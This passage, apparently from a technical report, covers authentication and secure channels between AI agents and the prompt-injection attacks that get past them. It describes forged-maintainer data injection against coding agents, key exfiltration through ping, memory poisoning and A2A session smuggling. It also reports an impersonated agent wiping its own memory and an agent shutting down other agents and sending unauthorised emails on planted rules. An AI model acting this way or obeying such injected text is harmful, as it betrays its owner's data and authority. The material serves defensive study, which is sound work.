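Blackburn and colleagues leave the decision to a person when a payment goes beyond what the agent may do alone, for instance because the payee is new. The person approves the exact details, and the system accepts no others. Checking a payee and an amount against an invoice takes a few seconds, but finding one leaked key in a long test report takes much longer. An owner who receives many requests to review such reports may stop reading them carefully.

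## Mutual authentication and protected channels between agents

Most of the checks so far help a service identify its caller, but when two agents on different machines work together, each needs evidence about the other. Suppose the owner wants a second opinion on some code, and a company offers a review agent at `https://review.example`. The coding agent would be sending private source code to a program it has never dealt with, and the review agent would be doing paid work for a caller it doesn't know.

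### What an agent card proves

The two agents could use A2A, which more than 150 organisations back, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, they would connect like this:

1. The coding agent downloads the review agent's card from `https://review.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`.
2. The card lists the review agent's addresses and the kinds of login it accepts. There are five: API keys, standard HTTP logins such as bearer tokens, OAuth, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS.
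3. The coding agent gets a credential outside A2A, for instance after its owner opens an account with the company.
4. The coding agent opens an encrypted connection and checks the server's TLS certificate.
5. It sends the task with its credential. The review agent must authenticate this request and every later one.

Encryption is mandatory in production, but the certificate check in step 4 is only recommended. A client that skips it may send its credential to an impostor. The list of logins in step 2 is also optional, so an agent that declares none can presumably accept anyone.

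In most of these logins, the review agent proves that it controls a private key for `review.example`, while the coding agent presents a secret that someone else could have copied.

### What a signature on the card adds

The coding agent relies on the card before it has any other reason to trust the review agent. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, an attacker who changes a card could send the client's calls to another host, remove a login requirement, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

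A2A therefore lets the publisher sign the card:

1. The publisher removes the signature field and any fields that A2A omits as defaults. It then writes the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes.
2. It signs those bytes together with a short header. The header identifies the signing key and may include a web address where clients can download the public key.
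3. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key.

An attacker who changes the address in a signed card invalidates the signature. But an attacker can also remove the signature, or sign the fake card with a new key and put that key's address in the header, in which case the check in step 3 succeeds. The client must know beforehand which keys belong to the company, or at least accept only keys from the company's own domain. Ghumare similarly writes that a valid signature shows that nobody altered the card, but the client must still decide whether to give work to the organisation that owns the key.

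Signing the card is optional, and A2A only recommends that clients verify at least one signature. In AG2, developers must turn on signing and verification separately, so a client may ignore a card's signature or receive a card without one. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* also documents a shortened card with five fields (name, description, interfaces, version and skills) and no signature. A client that receives only this version can't verify the original signature, because some of the signed content is missing.

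### Mutual TLS, message by message

In mutual TLS, the client and server check each other's certificates, whereas in ordinary TLS only the server has one. An agent can declare in its A2A card that it requires mutual TLS, but the entry contains only a free-text description, so the companies running the two agents must agree elsewhere on which certificate authorities to accept. certified's *Integrate with A2A* describes an open-source library that runs A2A over mutual TLS, so that the agents authenticate each other before they exchange any A2A messages.

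A2A recommends TLS 1.3 or later. In version 1.3, a mutual handshake works like this:

1. The coding agent sends a random value and a temporary public key, which it has just generated for this connection.
2. The review agent replies with its own random value and temporary public key. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's public key, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper can't compute it. From here on, they encrypt everything.
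3. The review agent requests a client certificate and sends its own certificate with a signature. The signature covers a hash of the entire exchange so far, including both random values, both temporary keys and the certificate. The review agent then sends a code computed from the shared secret, which confirms that both sides have the same record of the exchange.
4. The coding agent checks the certificate, the signature and the code. It then sends its own certificate, a signature over the exchange up to that point, and a code of its own.
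5. The review agent makes the same checks and is ready for the first request.

The random values prevent replay. If an attacker records the coding agent's signature from step 4 and sends it again later, the check fails because the signature covers the old values, and the review agent will have chosen a new random value and a new temporary key. In the same way, the coding agent's random value prevents an attacker from reusing an old signature from the review agent.

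The signatures also prevent man-in-the-middle attacks. To read the traffic, an attacker would have to replace the temporary keys in steps 1 and 2 with their own. The two agents would then have different records of the exchange, and neither would accept the other's signature.

A certificate identifies whoever holds the private key. It normally contains a domain name or program name, but as Zou and colleagues point out, it doesn't show who built an agent, which code the agent runs or who deployed it.

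### SPIFFE and short-lived identities

A certificate that lasts a year has to sit in a file for a year, where other programs may find it. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open standards for giving programs short-lived identities instead. Its best-known implementation, SPIRE, inspects a running process before issuing one:

1. An administrator writes rules on a central server. One might state that a process under account 1001, running a certain program on a certain machine, is `spiffe://review.example/reviewer`.
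2. A helper program on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The review agent connects to the helper through a Unix socket, without a password. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and inspects it. It can check the account, the program's path, a hash of the program file, or the container image.
4. If the process matches the rule, the helper gives it a private key and a certificate containing the SPIFFE name. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

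The review agent can then use the certificate for mutual TLS. Its configuration doesn't need to contain a permanent secret, and a stolen key soon becomes useless. SPIFFE also defines a token format for when mutual TLS isn't possible. These are bearer tokens, so anyone who copies one can use it until it expires.

The inspection can't distinguish two agents if the kernel reports the same details about both, so they would get the same name. Zou and colleagues also object that SPIFFE identifies a running program but doesn't record its developer, its operator or the limits on its authority. These gaps matter less within one company than between companies, because the administrator who writes the rules within a company usually knows all three.

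### InterSAGE's handshake

InterSAGE, the protocol that computes two agents' session rights, also defines how they authenticate. Each agent has an identity card that lists its developer, a hash of its code, its operator, and the setting in which it runs. A global registry checks these facts and signs the card. A protected component, which Zou and colleagues call the agent's kernel, holds its private key.

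If A is the coding agent and B the review agent, the published handshake works like this:

1. A's kernel looks up both identity cards and checks that the registry signed them and hasn't revoked them.
2. A's kernel generates a random value n_A, valid for 60 seconds, and signs it. It sends B's kernel the value and the signature σ_A.
3. B's kernel checks the signature against the public key on A's card. It then generates its own random value n_B, signs it, and sends back the value and the signature σ_B.
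4. A's kernel checks B's signature.
5. The kernels compute a shared secret, k = H(n_A ∥ σ_A ∥ n_B ∥ σ_B), where H is a hash function and ∥ means joining values together. Each issues a session token that contains k and the session's rights.

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept, replay and insert messages anywhere on the network, and they argue that fresh random values defeat replay. The steps as published don't achieve this. In TLS, each side signs a record that includes the other side's random value, which proves that the signature is new. In InterSAGE, each side signs only a value that it chose itself. The signature contains no time and no recipient, which allows the following attack:

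1. A contacts a malicious agent, C, and sends it n_A and σ_A.
2. C forwards both to B within 60 seconds.
3. B finds A's valid signature and sends C its own random value and signature.
4. C now has all four inputs and computes k. Unless something else identifies the connection, B believes that it shares a secret with A.

Anyone who can read the messages could also compute k, because all the inputs to k cross the network. Running the handshake inside TLS would keep outsiders from reading them but wouldn't stop C, because A connected to C on purpose. Having each agent sign both random values and both agents' names would help. Zou and colleagues leave the detailed protocol to later papers, which may include this change. The problem doesn't arise between two agents that share a kernel on the same computer, since their messages never leave that kernel.

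### MAGIQ's handshake

MAGIQ, the system with message budgets, ties each agent to a human user. A certificate authority certifies the user's public key, and the user signs each agent's name and public key. Before agent A contacts agent B, it asks a central provider, which checks that both agents' users allow the contact. The provider returns B's details with a signature that covers both agents' names and public keys.

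Avizheh and colleagues then run this handshake over mutual TLS, in a version designed to resist quantum computers:

1. A sends a random value r₁, its own details, its budgets and the first values from its hash chain. A signs all of this. It adds the provider's signature and its user's signature on the end of the chain.
2. B checks that the provider approved this pair of agents, that A signed the message, and that A's user signed the chain. The chain's hashes include B's name, so B couldn't pass the message to another agent as if A had meant it for that agent.
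3. B chooses a random value r₂ and computes a session key, k = H(r₁, r₂). It replies with r₂, its own budget and its own signed chain, plus a message authentication code, which only someone with k can compute.
4. A computes the same key and checks the code. Every later message carries a code of this kind.

If an attacker replays A's first message, B chooses a new r₂ and so derives a new key. The attacker doesn't know r₁, which was encrypted, so can't compute a valid code for the next message. Replaying an old reply from B also fails, because its code depends on an earlier r₁.

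A program that decrypts the TLS connection can compute the session key and forge the codes, because r₁ and r₂ both travel through that connection.

MAGIQ's signatures rely on hash functions because a large quantum computer could break most signatures in use today. Avizheh and colleagues cite draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would deprecate the vulnerable methods by 2030 and retire them by 2035. InterSAGE uses one of those methods, Ed25519, and would have to replace it.

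### Whom the two agents have to trust

| System | Who vouches for an agent | What else has to work honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Any certificate authority that the other side accepts | Whatever stores each private key |
| SPIFFE | The organisation's identity server | The helper and the operating system on each machine |
| InterSAGE | The global registry | The component that holds each agent's key |
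| MAGIQ | The agent's user, whom a certificate authority vouches for | The users' signing software and the provider |

If an InterSAGE agent's model follows an attacker's instructions, the attacker still can't extract the agent's private key. How well the key is protected depends on which of three storage options the installation uses. The weakest is a file that only the owner's account can read, which Zou and colleagues recommend for development and testing. The strongest is a hardware enclave. With any of the three, a dishonest registry could issue a card for an impostor.

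MAGIQ divides this trust between the provider and the user. The provider can't create a fake agent for a user because it doesn't have the user's signing key. Avizheh and colleagues assume that the provider follows the protocol but may study what it sees, including which agents contact one another. MAGIQ suits private owners better because they vouch for their own agents, but every user needs a certificate and well-protected signing software, which few people have.

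### Standards for agent identity

The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group is writing standards for how programs identify themselves across different systems. In its drafts, each program gets an identity token containing its public key and signs its requests with the matching private key. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to software agents, including AI agents. Both efforts build on methods that companies already use for other programs.

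*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system that China had designed but not yet launched. The launch was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and several of the researchers work for agencies that help to run the system. Each agent signs its actions with its own key pair, but the services it deals with don't learn who owns the agent. The Ministry of Public Security holds the owner's verified identity, and the State Information Center holds the link between the agent and a pseudonym. An authority that wants to identify the owner must compel both agencies to disclose what they hold.

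He and colleagues acknowledge that this separation is organisational, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. The system doesn't require every subagent to register separately. Those that share their parent's MCP server inherit its link to the owner, which is enough to find a responsible person but not to determine which subagent acted.

### When a proxy ends the encryption

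A protected channel prevents outsiders from reading messages (secrecy) or changing them unnoticed (integrity). TLS provides both, but only between the two programs that hold the connection's keys.

One of those programs is often a proxy. The review company might place one at `review.example` to filter requests and distribute them among several servers. The coding agent's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which decrypts each request and sends it on over a second connection. This has several consequences:

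- The proxy can read and change everything, including the code under review and any bearer token. If an attacker takes over the proxy, so can the attacker.
- The coding agent has checked the proxy's certificate, not the review agent's.
- The review agent doesn't see the coding agent's certificate. The proxy has to pass on the identity, usually in a header. If the review agent also accepts that header from other programs, any of them can claim to be the coding agent.
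- The second connection may be unencrypted. Anyone who can capture traffic on the company's internal network can then read the requests.

Owners can have the same arrangement on their side. Some companies install their own certificate authority on employees' computers so that a proxy can decrypt and scan all outgoing traffic. The coding agent then accepts a certificate for `review.example` that the proxy created, unless the agent requires a particular key.

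### Who can read traffic on loopback

Unencrypted loopback traffic doesn't pass through the network hardware, but some programs on the same computer can capture it:

- The administrator can, and so can any program with the relevant privilege. On Linux this is `CAP_NET_RAW`.
- Ordinary users may be able to if someone has installed a capture tool and relaxed its permissions. Wireshark, a popular tool for inspecting network traffic, can be set up this way on Linux and macOS. On Windows, the capture driver Npcap lets every user capture traffic unless the installer restricts it to administrators.
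- A container that shares the host's network also shares its loopback interface. Docker gives containers `CAP_NET_RAW` by default, so a program that runs as root in such a container can normally capture the host's loopback traffic.

The housemate's program usually belongs to none of these groups, so it can't listen to the coding agent's connection.

Encryption helps against someone who can capture packets but can't read the agents' files or memory, such as a user of a shared capture tool. It does nothing against an administrator, who can read the keys from the service's memory, and adds little against a malicious package running as the owner.

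The more common benefit of TLS on loopback is that the client can verify the service's identity. A client that checks for the mail service's certificate disconnects from an impostor on the same port before sending its token. Public certificate authorities don't issue certificates for `localhost`, so the service has to create its own, and the client has to get it from somewhere the impostor can't tamper with, such as a file in the owner's home directory. The private key must also be stored where the housemate can't read it.

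Traffic to a loopback address also needs encryption when it is forwarded to another machine. Developers often forward a local port to a remote computer. An SSH tunnel encrypts that traffic, but a simple forwarding program may send it over the network in plain text.

### Signing and encrypting individual messages

Two agents can protect a message itself, so that the protection survives a proxy. HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard, lets the sender choose which parts of a request to sign:

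1. The coding agent computes a hash of the request's body and puts it in a header.
2. It lists the parts it wants to protect, such as the method, the address, the hash and the authorization header. It adds the time and a random value.
3. It signs the list and the listed parts with its private key and attaches the signature.
4. The proxy decrypts the connection, adds its own headers and forwards the request.
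5. The review agent recomputes the body's hash and checks the signature, the time and whether it has seen the random value before.

The proxy can still read the request but can't change a signed part without invalidating the signature. It can change anything the coding agent didn't sign, so the review agent must reject requests whose signatures don't cover everything it acts on. The review agent also needs to get the coding agent's public key from a source other than the proxy.

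A signature is stronger evidence than a message authentication code like those in MAGIQ, because only the holder of the private key can produce it, and the review agent could show it to a third party later. Both sides know the key for a message authentication code, so either could have computed it. MAGIQ uses hash chains to compensate for this.

He and colleagues describe agents signing once per session, once per call, or once per message. More frequent signing makes it easier to trace a harmful action to an agent, but it also lets a service connect more of that agent's activity over time. The Chinese system signs once per call at services that require signing. That would also be sensible for the laptop's mail service, since the owner may later want to explain each call.

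To keep a proxy from reading a message, the sender has to encrypt it with the recipient's public key. The proxy then can't inspect it for attacks or leaked data, so companies may not allow this for whole requests. Encryption is better suited to single fields, such as credentials. In A2A, an agent can ask its client for another credential during a task. If that credential passes through a chain of agents in ordinary messages, every agent in between can read it. A2A recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it or, where that isn't possible, encrypting it for that agent and making it unusable by any other.

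### MCP's headers must match the body

Since revision 2026-07-28, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has required clients to copy the kind of request from the body into the `Mcp-Method` header and the name of the tool into `Mcp-Name`. A gateway in front of several MCP servers can then choose a server or apply a limit without reading the body.

Copying creates a risk, because two programs may act on different copies. Suppose a gateway lets the browsing agent search mail but not send it:

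1. The browsing agent sends a request whose header contains `search_mail` and whose body contains `send_mail`.
2. The gateway reads the header and lets the request through.
3. The mail service reads the body and sends the message.

The Model Context Protocol requires the mail service to compare the two and, if they differ, reject the request with the error `HeaderMismatch`. The service must also reject requests without the required headers. Some headers contain encoded text, which the service must decode before comparing them.

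Older servers don't make this comparison. A gateway that applies rules based on headers should therefore check the protocol version in each request and reject requests whose version is missing or too old. Otherwise, dishonest clients may be able to evade its rules.

A server can also have clients copy individual arguments into headers, and clients must support this. In the specification's example, the client copies a database query's region into a header so that a gateway can route the query correctly. Proxies often log headers, so a developer who marks a password or a customer's name for copying may spread it to places that never store request bodies.

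Comparing the headers with the body detects contradictions between them, but a proxy that changes the tool's name in both still produces a valid request. Only a signature over the body and headers would reveal the change.

### Making a stolen token useless elsewhere

Suppose an attacker finds the coding agent's token for the project tracker in a log file. If it is a bearer token, the attacker can use it from any computer. With proof of possession, the caller must also show that it controls a private key, which the log doesn't contain.

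A certificate-bound token uses mutual TLS for this:

1. The coding agent requests a token over a mutual TLS connection. The authorization server includes a hash of the agent's certificate in the token.
2. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the tracker and presents the token.
3. The tracker computes the hash of the certificate used for that connection and compares it with the hash in the token.

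The attacker can present the token and even the certificate, which isn't secret, but can't sign the handshake. The coding agent can create the certificate itself, because the certificate only has to show that the program using the token is the one that received it. If a proxy ends the encryption, it must pass the certificate to the tracker in a way the tracker can trust.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) works without client certificates. The agent generates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent sends the token and a newly signed proof:

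| Content of the proof | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | The coding agent's key | Using the token with another key |
| Method and address | POST to `https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp` | Using the proof at another service |
| Hash of the token | | Using the proof with another token |
| Time | 14:03:10 | Using an old proof |
| Random identifier | | Using the proof twice, if the tracker remembers identifiers |
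| Random value from the tracker (optional) | | Preparing proofs in advance |

The last row covers an attacker who controls the coding agent for a few minutes and has it sign proofs dated next week. The tracker can prevent this attack by requiring each proof to include a value that the tracker hasn't issued at the time of the attack.

DPoP protects MCP less precisely than it protects many other interfaces. A typical web interface has a different address for each operation, so a proof for reading a ticket isn't valid for deleting it. MCP sends every request to the same address by POST and names the tool in the body, which the proof doesn't cover. A proof that the agent signed for `read_ticket` is therefore also valid for `close_ticket`. An attacker who intercepts the request at a proxy could change the tool before the request reaches the tracker. If the tracker doesn't record the identifiers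 of proofs it has received, an attacker who copies both the token and the proof can use them to call any tool the token permits until the proof is too old. An HTTP message signature that covers the body would prevent an attacker from changing the tool.

Neither method helps if the attacker can use the private key. A security chip can prevent a malicious package from copying the key, but the package may still be able to use the chip to sign while it runs on the laptop. In that case, the package can use the token on the laptop, although the token remains useless elsewhere, as intended.

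### Which bindings identify one session

Channel binding ties a login or token to one encrypted connection. In TLS, both ends can derive a value, called an exporter value, from the connection's secrets. This value never crosses the network and is different for every connection. If the client includes the value in what it signs, the server can compare it with its own. An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the server, so the two values don't match.

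Many methods with similar names provide less than this. In *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*, Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025) analysed FIDO UAF, a standard that lets people log in to websites with a device instead of a password. The server sends a random challenge, the person unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs a hash that includes the challenge. The hash can also include data about the TLS connection, but the standard doesn't require it.

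The researchers modelled registration and login with each of the standard's bindings, with no binding, and with the exporter value, which the standard doesn't support. They used software that explores every essentially different way an attacker could interfere with a protocol.

| Binding | What the signed data identifies | One session only? |
|---|---|---|
| Token binding or channel ID | A key pair that the client generated | No |
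| Server endpoint | A hash of the server's certificate | No |
| Server certificate | The server's certificate | No |
| TLS exporter value | One TLS connection | Yes |

The first three rows each identify one end of the connection. The signed data stays valid for other connections with the same end, which can let an attacker move a challenge between sessions:

1. The attacker starts a login at a bank and receives a challenge.
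2. The attacker passes the challenge to the victim's client in a different session.
3. The victim approves what looks like an ordinary login, and the device signs the challenge.
4. The attacker sends the signature to the bank and is logged in as the victim.

The victim's client is a confused deputy in this attack. Golaszewski and colleagues compare the flaw to one in the 1978 Needham–Schroeder protocol, which also failed to tie a secret value to its source. They carried out the attack against eBay's open-source UAF server, which had FIDO certification but no channel binding. They reported the flaw in August 2023 and received no reply, and eBay seems to have abandoned the project.

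The standard also allows a server to continue when it can't verify a binding, for instance because a company's proxy sits between the client and the server. This keeps employees from losing access. But an attacker intercepting the connection causes the same kind of mismatch, so a server that ignores mismatches also accepts the attacker's connection.

The study concerns human login and assumes that the attacker can't interfere with communication between the client and the device that signs. That assumption would often be wrong on a laptop where agents install packages, but the study's distinction between an endpoint and a session still applies to agents. Certificate-bound tokens and DPoP both tie a token to the client's key, so they belong with the first row of the table. Developers usually want this, because an agent may open dozens of connections during one job, and a token tied to a single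 connection would stop working whenever the network dropped.

The exporter value is more useful when two agents first authenticate. If InterSAGE's agents included it in their signatures, B would reject a signature that C forwarded from A. A would have signed the value from its connection with C, which would not match the value from B's own connection.

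## What an authenticated agent can still get wrong

A request can pass every check on the laptop and still not be what the owner wanted, as in the earlier example of the API key hidden in the test report.

### Three premises

The problem follows from a short argument:

1. Authentication shows which key or process sent a request.
2. An agent's requests depend on text it has read.
3. Some of that text comes from outsiders.

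A correctly authenticated request may therefore carry an outsider's wishes.

Authentication identifies a key or a process. Attestation can add which program is running, and a task-bound credential can add which job the request belongs to, but neither records what the model read before it chose the action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security firms, notes that even a known maintainer's signature on documentation proves only where it came from. The content may still be unsafe or wrong.

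It is harder to judge how far an agent's requests depend on what it reads. An agent has to use what it reads to fix a bug from an error message or answer an email. But developers train models not to obey instructions they find in data, and the training works quite well against known attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 such attacks from a public benchmark against an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded. According to the position paper, attackers who keep adapting their text have done better against other defences. More importantly, an agent also takes facts, such as who wrote a comment, from what it reads. When Choi and colleagues forged facts of this kind, 49.1% of their attacks on the same agent succeeded.

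How much outside text an agent reads depends on its job. An agent that only reformats its owner's files may read none, whereas a browsing agent reads little else. Outside text can also become mixed with the user's own, because agents store what they read. The position paper describes an attack in which a malicious document or website caused ChatGPT's macOS application to save the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory, among the user's own preferences. The application then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

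### How the model loses track of a verified sender

Suppose the mail provider has verified that a message came from Dana's address. The result reaches the model like this:

1. The provider keeps the sender's address and the body of the message in separate fields. The person who writes the body can't write in the address field.
2. The mail service returns both fields as JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks and braces to separate them. If the body contains a quotation mark, the service puts a backslash in front of it to show that it belongs to the body.
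3. The host adds this text to the model's context, where it becomes part of one long sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The owner's request is in the same sequence.
4. The model works out from the pattern of the text where one message ends and the next begins.

A JSON parser follows the rule about backslashes exactly, but the model only estimates the structure. If a stranger's message contains text that looks like the end of that message and the start of another from Dana, the model may read it as two messages. The context still contains the verified address, but it also contains a forged one that looks much the same.

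Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They separate the model's input into instructions I, trusted data D_T (such as the sender's address) and untrusted data D_U (such as the body), to which the attacker adds D_A. In the better-known kind of prompt injection, the model responds roughly as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

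In agent data injection, it responds as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

A forged-data attack contains no foreign instructions, and the agent keeps working on the task its owner gave it. A filter that looks for foreign instructions therefore has nothing to detect. One such filter detected none of the 108 forged-data attacks in the study.

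The researchers also tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without an agent, asking simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. The attacks succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases with JSON and in 33% to 100% with summaries of web pages. Forgeries worked even with the wrong punctuation. With GPT-5.2, dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked almost as often as quotation marks with backslashes. All six models date from the second half of 2025, so newer ones may resist better, but the problem remains as long as models receive trusted and untrusted text in one sequence.

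### Forged maintainers in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Choi and colleagues carried out the attack against three widely used coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. It exploits a sensible precaution:

1. A developer finds a public discussion of an error on GitHub and tells the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer recommends.
2. The agent fetches the comments. GitHub supplies each author's name and role, which commenters can't change.
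3. An attacker has posted a comment whose text imitates a second comment, apparently by a maintainer, that recommends a command.
4. The model reads the attacker's single comment as two and proposes the command as the maintainer's fix.
5. The agent asks the developer for approval. If the developer agrees, the attacker's command runs on the developer's machine.

GitHub recorded authorship correctly throughout, and the attacker needed no access beyond the ability to comment. The result was the same whether the agent fetched the comments with GitHub's command-line program or its MCP server.

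In a second attack on the same three agents, the description of a proposed code change imitated the record of a tool call. The agent then merged a malicious change it had never examined, as if it had already fetched the code and found it harmless. A third attack targeted browser agents, which number the buttons on a page. A product review that reused the number of the "Buy Now" button caused the agent to click that button. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted this attack because it gives page elements random identifiers that a reviewer can't predict. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

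The tool could prevent the GitHub attack by using ordinary code to remove every comment not written by a maintainer before the model reads anything. This works for rules that the developer can state in advance. Even then, a maintainer who quotes an outsider's comment would let its text back in.

### Do narrow rights and confirmation limit the damage?

A reader could accept the whole argument and still object that it matters little in practice if the agent has limited permissions and a person confirms its risky actions.

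For narrow rights, the evidence is fairly encouraging. Choi and colleagues tested several defences in simulated workplaces, with 108 forged-data attacks and 96 ordinary tasks:

| Defence, in addition to the model's training | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Narrow policy for tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
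| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

The narrow policy more than halved the attacks but lowered task completion by about five percentage points. It failed when it didn't restrict the value the attacker had changed. Random labels make trusted fields hard to imitate, but they didn't help when the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding a forged transaction to a total.

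Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed little more than a third of its tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why strict tracking reduces task completion so much. When a model combines text from several sources, nobody can yet determine which source influenced which part of the output. A cautious system therefore has to label the output with all of them, and soon almost everything counts as untrusted.

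Narrow rights also limit what an agent can open more effectively than where the contents go afterwards. The position paper analyses eleven real attacks on agents. Excessive rights contributed to at least six, but in all eleven the system failed to control the flow of information. The cases were selected for the paper, so these counts don't show how common each failure is, but they suggest that a list of permitted tools is not enough on its own.

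The evidence that asking users for confirmation helps is weaker. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, asked the user before clicking but didn't name the button. The coding agents showed the command with the model's mistaken explanation that a maintainer had recommended it. A developer who trusted the explanation would approve the command. Choi and colleagues also tried a second model as a supervisor. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason for only one of those referrals.

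An agent can also take a harmful action without having to ask for confirmation. Claude Code once required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, because the developers had treated it as harmless. The position paper describes how hidden instructions in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the address it gave to `ping`. Looking up that address delivered the keys to the attacker.

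A prompt would be more useful if it contained facts the model hadn't written. In the GitHub attack, the agent could have taken the real author's name and role directly from GitHub's reply and displayed them next to the command.

### Session smuggling between two authenticated agents

The outsider may also be an agent that has proved its identity. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on A2A that it calls agent session smuggling. A2A lets two agents exchange several messages about one task, so a remote agent can ask questions before it delivers its result. The researchers built a financial assistant that worked for a user and a malicious research assistant that it contacted over A2A:

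1. The user asks the financial assistant for their investment portfolio, and then for a briefing on the AI market.
2. The financial assistant passes the second request to the research assistant.
3. Before answering, the research assistant asks a series of harmless-looking questions. In its answers, the financial assistant gradually reveals its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation.
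4. The research assistant delivers the briefing. In an ordinary chat window, the user would see only this final result.

In a second demonstration, the extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

Mutual TLS and a signed agent card would not have prevented either attack, because the research assistant was the agent it appeared to be. Signed cards keep out impostors, as Unit 42 notes, but not a trusted agent that somebody has taken over. Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in use. Its two demonstrations show that the attack is possible but do not measure how often it would work.

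Unit 42 argues that MCP is less exposed, since most MCP servers don't use AI models or remember earlier calls. Developers usually build servers this way, but the protocol doesn't require it. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, for example, changed its behaviour after its second use.

Unit 42's main recommendation is that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the application or a phone notification. This would probably have stopped the share purchase, because the notification would have shown an order the user never gave. It is less suited to the leaked conversation, which consisted of ordinary questions and answers. Unit 42 also suggests comparing each incoming message with the user's original request and ending the session if the subject changes. A demand to buy shares is clearly out of place in a news briefing,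 but a question about which companies the user has invested in might pass as relevant.

### Impersonating the owner in a new chat channel

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in agents that ran continuously and dealt with many people. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used and attacked six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account, memory files and command line, and communicated with people through the chat service Discord. A token protected each agent's web interface, but an attacker could send the agent a chat message without the token.

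One of the researchers tried to pass as the owner of an agent called Ash:

1. The researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris.
2. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's Discord user ID was still the same, and refused.
3. The researcher opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions, and accepted the researcher as its owner.
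4. On the researcher's instructions, Ash wiped the files that contained its memory and settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

Discord had identified the account correctly in both channels, but in the new channel the model judged identity by the display name and the tone of the messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's permanent instructions. This would help, but the model would still be responsible for comparing the IDs. A safer design would have the gateway compare them in ordinary code and reject privileged commands from anyone but the owner, whatever the model concludes.

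Another researcher gained lasting influence over Ash without impersonating anyone. They persuaded the agent to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a GitHub page that the researcher could edit, and they later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. Following these rules, Ash tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents without being asked.

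Both attacks succeeded against a single agent, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and the study wasn't designed to measure how often such attacks work. Some other attempts failed. In one, the agents recognised the attempted manipulation, and in another, an agent refused to help forge an email. Still, one success shows that a safeguard isn't reliable, and this one failed as soon as the attacker changed channels.

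### How correct checks can add up to an unsafe whole

Several checks worked in the forged-maintainer attack. GitHub correctly identified the account that posted the comment, TLS protected the comment on its way to the laptop, and the tool reported the right author. The agent the developer had started then issued the command, and the developer approved it.

Each authentication check confirms only that a message came from the previous party in the chain. A proxy can forward a signed comment with its signature intact, but if a model reads the comment and writes a new command, the signature doesn't cover that command. The operating system can establish that the agent issued the command, but not whose text led to it.

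The same can happen inside a single agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, examined the code that connects an agent's model to the computer. One component assembles the model's input and another interprets its output. Others select tools, load add-ons, write to memory and check permissions. Each component may work properly while the combination remains unsafe:

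- The model refuses a dangerous request, but the component that interprets its output drops the refusal.
- An add-on is harmless in normal use, but the agent runs its setup code before checking permissions.
- A sandbox confines the command line, but another component opens files outside it.

### No boundary inside a local agent

Zhang and colleagues point out that every component of a local agent such as OpenClaw runs with the full rights of the user who started the agent. The other components therefore can't contain a mistake in one of them. The mail service is a separate program, so it can refuse a request from the coding agent. The coding agent's permission check is not separated from its add-on loader in this way, so if an attacker gets code into the loader, that code can open the owner's files directly without going through the permission check. AutoJack exploited a similar arrangement,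 in which one unprotected route gave access to all of the developer's rights.

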